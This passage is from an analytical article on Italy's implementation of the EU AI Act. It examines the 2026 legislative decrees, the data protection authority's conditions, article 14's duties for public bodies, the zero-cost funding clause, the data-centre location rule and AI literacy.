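Members of the working group would also receive no fee or expenses. In April 2024 LeggeZero expressed the hope that the era of unpaid expert committees was over, and said that institutions needed adequate resources for sandboxes, among other things. The lack of a fee matters less for agency officials, who already have a salary, than for the university researchers whom the group is supposed to involve in individual projects.

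The Garante also found that the draft gave it no role in sandbox projects that use personal data, although article 57(10) of the AI Act requires data protection authorities to be involved. The Garante made its favourable opinion conditional on correcting this.

### From two drafts to two decrees

The cabinet approved two draft decrees on 10 June 2026 (Consiglio dei Ministri, *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026*, 2026). In a commentary that month, the technology lawyer Alessandro Ferrari (2026) explained that one covered the authorities, penalties, sandboxes, training and work, and the other covered police use of AI and civil and criminal liability. Both drafts were preliminary and could still change.

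The first draft of the decree reached the Senate on 3 July as Government Act 421. Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with parliament, asked the committees to examine it urgently, before four consultative opinions had arrived. Two of these were from AgID and ACN, the agencies whose powers the decree was meant to define.

The Garante adopted its opinion on 14 July and publicised it in its newsletter on 29 July. It set three conditions besides the one on its place in the sandbox. It wanted the same power as the other authorities to issue guidelines, and a clear reference to its own procedure for imposing fines. It also asked whether the state would be directly liable for the conformity checks that the Garante must sometimes carry out. This last condition concerns an awkward feature of the EU system, under which the Garante may have to certify some of the systems it later supervises.

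The decree on liability and policing, Legislative Decree 160/2026, came out first, with effect from 30 September. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), it allows real-time biometric identification if a judicial authority approves, and in civil cases it presumes that a violation caused the damage.

Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, the decree on the authorities, appeared in the official journal on 8 October and entered into force on 23 October, a little over a year after Law 132/2025. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* describes the same division of roles among AgID, ACN, the three financial regulators and the Garante as in the draft. It calls the arrangement coordinated and harmonious, a much more favourable view of the overlap than LeggeZero took in 2025. The final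 text has 54 articles, according to Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026), three more than the draft, so some details may have changed, including the Garante's part in the sandbox.

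## Public administration: duties, money and skills

AgID and ACN supervise public bodies as well as companies. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 sets the basic rules for public offices that use AI. LeggeZero and Belisario raised few objections to its principles but doubted that offices would have the money and knowledge to follow them.

### What article 14 requires

The first paragraph, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale text, lets public bodies use AI to work more efficiently, finish procedures sooner, and offer citizens and firms more and better services. Almost any use would serve one of these purposes, so the list excludes very little. Public bodies must ensure that the people affected can know how the AI works and that its use is traceable. The law doesn't define either requirement. Presumably an applicant should be able to get an understandable account of the data and criteria that affected the decision,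 and the office should keep records that would let someone reconstruct what the system did.

Under the second paragraph, AI may only support official decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and is solely responsible for the decision and the procedure behind it. An official therefore cannot blame the software for a wrongful refusal. The paragraph probably does not protect the supplier of a defective system, because it concerns responsibility for administrative acts rather than product liability.

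The third paragraph requires public bodies to adopt technical, organisational and training measures for the responsible use of AI. The fourth requires them to do so with the staff, equipment and money they already have.

### How much of this was new?

LeggeZero wrote in April 2024 that the draft rules were not particularly innovative and repeated principles that legislation and the courts had long established. The case law largely supports this.

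The main rulings came from the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, in 2019. Teachers hired under a 2015 school reform had challenged the algorithm that assigned their posts. It had sent some of them far from home while, they said, lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted. In judgment 2270, in April, the court accepted that the ministry could use an algorithm, but only if the teachers and the judge could understand its rules. Judgment 8472, in December, also required that people be able to learn that a decision was automated and what logic it followed, even if the software company wanted to keep this secret. A human must be able to check and reject the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate.

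These principles were already in legislation before the AI bill existed. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code applies them to procurement. It also requires public bodies to publish a list of the automated tools they use for procurement, a requirement that Article 14 of the AI bill does not include.

LeggeZero was therefore right about knowability and human responsibility. The explicit duty to make AI use traceable and the duty to train users are newer, and article 14 covers all administrative work, not just procurement. Repeating existing principles in the law also has some value, because the head of a small municipal office is more likely to read a statute than Council of State judgments.

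The teachers' algorithm followed fixed rules that programmers had written, so the ministry could in principle explain every assignment. Explanation is harder for the many current AI systems that learn their behaviour from data. Belisario told senators in 2024 that even developers cannot explain some outputs. Article 14 applies the courts' standard to such systems without indicating what kind of explanation would be enough.

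### Who has to declare what?

When the law entered into force in October 2025, Belisario told Sandonnini that articles 11, 13 and 14 require firms, professionals and public bodies to declare which AI systems they use and how. This summary understates the differences between the three articles.

| Article | Who informs | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Employers and others who commission work | Workers | The use of AI, in the cases set out in a 1997 decree on employment conditions |
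| 13 | Lawyers, accountants and other professionals | Clients | The AI systems the professional uses, in clear, simple and full terms |
| 14 | Public bodies | People affected | How the AI works, with its use traceable |

His reading fits article 13 well but is too broad for article 11, because the 1997 decree, as amended in 2023, concerns fully automated systems that make decisions about workers or monitor them. A firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot would have nothing to declare under it. The duty seems to have widened since then. In November 2026, NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* reported that employers must tell workers about systems that affect decisions, and that an employee can ask how much AI influenced a particular decision.

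Article 14 does not mention declarations, and it does not require an office to name the product it uses or to publish anything. Still, nobody can find out how a system works without knowing that the office uses it, so the article must imply some disclosure. Belisario's summary is reasonable as practical advice to a public body, but it makes the duty sound more definite than it is.

Belisario called these duties right in principle but was more worried about compliance. He asked whether people who already use AI understand it well enough to offer real rather than bureaucratic transparency. The Movimento Forense, a lawyers' association, made the same point more harshly about article 13. In a statement that Sandonnini quotes, it predicted standardised, useless notices and asked for the duty to be repealed or reduced to a bare declaration that the lawyer uses AI. Such a declaration would be easier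 to write but would tell the client less, which is hard to reconcile with Belisario's aim of real transparency.

### An example: sorting benefit applications

Suppose a municipality receives 2,000 applications for a rent subsidy and buys an AI system that scores each household's need and ranks the applications. Article 14 permits this, since the purpose is to shorten the procedure. A family ranked too low to receive the subsidy must be able to learn how the system works, including which facts about a household raise or lower its score. The municipality should also keep the score, the data behind it, the software version, and a note of any change an official made.

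An official must then approve the ranking and answer for it. If she has two working weeks, she can spend a little over two minutes on each application. She will probably accept most of the scores, the habit Belisario warned senators about when he compared AI with satellite navigation. Article 14 makes her solely responsible but does not set a minimum level of checking. A court could still annul the decision if her review were only a formality, because the 2019 case law requires a person who can actually reject the result.

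The AI Act will add much more detailed duties once its rules on high-risk systems apply. The scoring system would be high-risk, so the municipality would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it was using the system. Article 14 of the Italian law would matter more for a simpler tool that only flagged missing documents, because the article applies to any AI that a public body uses, and the AI Act may not treat such a tool as high-risk.

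### A law without new money

The municipality in the example would have to pay for the records, the explanations and the training out of its existing budget. Besides the paragraph in article 14, the law has a general financial invariance clause in article 27, which bars it from creating new costs for public finances. Articles 10, 12, 19 and 24 repeat the restriction for digital health services, the observatory on AI at work, the committee that steers the national strategy, and the government's decrees.

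LeggeZero considered this clause so important that it opened its April 2024 analysis of the bill with it, although the clause was then the last article in the draft, article 26. It called the wording sadly familiar from the "zero-cost reforms" of the previous twenty years, above all the Digital Administration Code. By its account, those reforms stayed on paper for lack of money, and this caused Italy's technological backwardness. It hoped parliament would find the funds. In March 2025 it reported that the Senate had not done so, and in June it listed the clause among the bill's unresolved problems. That October, Belisario also called the law "zero-cost" under his own name.

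The historical argument is plausible but incomplete. LeggeZero gives no figures, and a lack of money is only one possible reason why digital reforms fail. Italy has thousands of municipalities, many too small to employ a technology specialist, and more money would not by itself solve that. The clause restricts only what this law can spend. The government can fund the same work through the annual budget or European programmes, as it did when it used the EU's recovery fund for digital projects in public offices. But that money depends on later decisions, whereas the duties in article 14 already apply.

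The clause exempts less spending than LeggeZero suggested. In issue 66, LeggeZero quoted the clause, which exempts article 21, and concluded that the promotion of AI had no funding apart from one billion euros for companies. That billion was in article 21 of the original draft. In the version LeggeZero quoted, and in the law, article 21 instead gives the Foreign Ministry €300,000 a year for 2025 and 2026 to try out AI in its services to citizens and firms. This is the only new cost the clause allows, and the money comes from a reserve for the same ministry.

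The billion, now in article 23, is not new money either. The article authorises investments of up to that amount from a venture capital fund that parliament created in 2018. The fund can buy stakes in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications, but it can't pay for a municipal AI project or an inspector at ACN. This strengthens LeggeZero's objection, because even the sum it treated as an exception adds nothing to public spending.

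Its comparison with France works less well. LeggeZero contrasted Italy's clause with the 109 billion euros that France had announced for AI projects, as an example of countries allocating huge sums. President Emmanuel Macron announced that figure in February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris. It consists mostly of investment promised by private and foreign investors, largely for data centres. The biggest items were a campus backed by the United Arab Emirates, at 30 to 50 billion, and 20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield. The total reflects France's appeal to investors far more than how well the French state funds its regulators or trains its officials. Comparing the two countries' public spending on AI would have been fairer.

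### The government's answer and the teachers' 100 million

The government's answer, given in the clause itself, is that public bodies must manage with the staff, equipment and money they already have. Article 24(6) applies the same rule to the bodies that carry out the decrees. The rule determines where the resources must come from but does not show that they are sufficient. The government had admitted that AgID did not have enough staff.

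However, it announced a large sum for training. On 4 August 2026, the cabinet gave final approval to the decree on authorities and training, which included 100 million euros for training teachers, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). Education Minister Giuseppe Valditara called it a promise kept, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *Scuola e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), which also reported that generative AI would enter the upper-secondary curriculum. The decree still included the sum when it was published in the official journal in October, according to Zazoom's *Il decreto sull’intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026).

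Article 24 forbids decrees made under its delegations from adding to public costs, so the 100 million euros should be money the state had already set aside, which the decree directs to AI training. This makes little difference to the teachers, and the funding partly answers LeggeZero's complaint of June 2025 that the bill provided nothing for AI literacy. But Italy has roughly 900,000 state-school teachers, so the sum comes to about 110 euros each, and none of it is for the official who has to approve the list of rent subsidies.

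### Where should public-sector AI run?

Parliament did try to impose one expensive new requirement on public bodies, which was to run AI systems for public use on servers in Italy. The Senate put this requirement in article 6 and exempted only military operations abroad. According to LeggeZero, the aim was to protect national sovereignty and the security of citizens' "sensitive data".

LeggeZero objected that the rule was in an article on national security and defence but seemed to apply much more widely. The rest of that article mostly exempts the intelligence services, the armed forces and some police work from the law, so an ordinary municipality would not expect to find a rule about its own software there. LeggeZero thought the uncertainty could slow public purchases of AI. It also cited a report in Il Sole 24 Ore that large technology companies were alarmed, because many AI services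 run on servers in other countries, including other EU states.

There is a real security argument for the rule. Italian authorities can inspect a data centre in Italy, and a foreign government cannot seize its machines or cut them off. For some state data, this is worth paying for. But location does not protect a server from hackers, and American law can require a US company to hand over data it holds abroad. A system run by such a company in Milan would have satisfied the Senate's rule and still carried that risk. The rule would also have applied equally to secret files and to a chatbot that gives a public library's opening hours.

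The Chamber deleted the paragraph in June 2025. LeggeZero approvingly described the result as a more flexible approach that avoided rigid geographical barriers. It did not mention that another article of the bill still included a preference for Italian data centres.

Article 5(1)(d) directs the state and other public authorities to steer procurement platforms so that buyers of AI can favour solutions that keep and process "strategic data" in data centres in Italy, with backup and recovery arrangements also in Italy. Buyers can also favour models with high standards of security and of transparency about how developers trained them. These preferences must respect competition law, non-discrimination and proportionality.

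The surviving provision is much weaker than the deleted one because it allows a preference where the Senate had imposed a duty, and only for strategic data. The law does not define that term, but Italy's rules on cloud services for public bodies use it for data whose compromise could harm national security. If buyers read the term the same way, the preference would not cover data on the municipality's rent subsidies. If they read it more broadly, a supplier with servers in France or Germany could lose contracts for no good security reason, which is roughly what the European Commission had worried about.

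### Can the law work without AI literacy?

Belisario told Sandonnini that the central issue was AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI competently and understand its risks, rather than money or the number of decrees. Without it, he said, no law could really work. He thought the only solution was for institutions, professional bodies, trade associations and the media to build skills faster. He mentioned lawyers whom courts had penalised for relying on AI "hallucinations", false statements these systems sometimes produce. He also wanted people to learn about AI for its benefits, including economic growth and better work, not only to avoid penalties.

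LeggeZero has a commercial interest in this subject. Its March 2025 issue analysing the Senate's bill also advertised its own 24-hour course for people who want to lead AI projects in public administration. Belisario, a member of the group, names training as the only solution. The commercial interest does not make him wrong, but it is relevant when assessing his claim.

His claim is too strong as a statement about every law, because prosecutors can apply the deepfake offence even if most of the public has never heard of it. The claim is much more convincing for article 14, where the safeguard is a person's judgement. An official who does not understand why the system gave a family a low score cannot explain the score to them and has no good basis for overruling it.

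By 2026 the government was using similar language. In June the Consiglio dei Ministri described training as the enabling condition of the national AI strategy. Parliament's instructions for the decree, in Article 24, also covered training in detail, but mainly for groups other than civil servants. They include AI training by professional associations, stronger science and technology teaching in schools, and courses in universities and technical institutes. They cover civil servants only through a general reference to literacy and training. The title of the draft that the Senato della Repubblica received in July mentions the authorities' powers and the use of AI in training, but not public administration.

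In January 2025, before the law existed, the minister for public administration directed that public employees should receive 40 hours of training a year, on subjects that include digital skills and AI. This is more concrete than article 14's third paragraph, which gives no number of hours. It also weakens the idea that Italy was imposing duties on officials while doing nothing to prepare them. How well the training prepares them for those duties depends largely on how many of the hours go to AI, since the programme also covers leadership and other general skills.

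AgID did not open a consultation on draft guidelines for developing AI systems in public administration until 11 March 2026, five months after the law entered into force. PAI's *Italy's AgID Opens Public Consultation on Draft AI Development Guidelines* (2026) reports that the draft was not binding and set out seven general principles from Law 132/2025, including transparency, data quality and respect for fundamental rights. Such guidelines are most useful to ministries and large agencies that build their own systems. A small municipality usually buys a finished product, and restating the law's principles would not help its staff judge whether a particular scoring system is fair.

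Article 14 comes close to the kind of unapplied law that Belisario considered worse than no law, because it makes the official solely responsible and requires her employer to train her, but provides no money for the training. If she is never trained, she is held responsible for a system she does not understand. Repealing the article would not help her much, because the Council of State's rulings would still require her to check the system's results, and the AI Act would still apply to the system.
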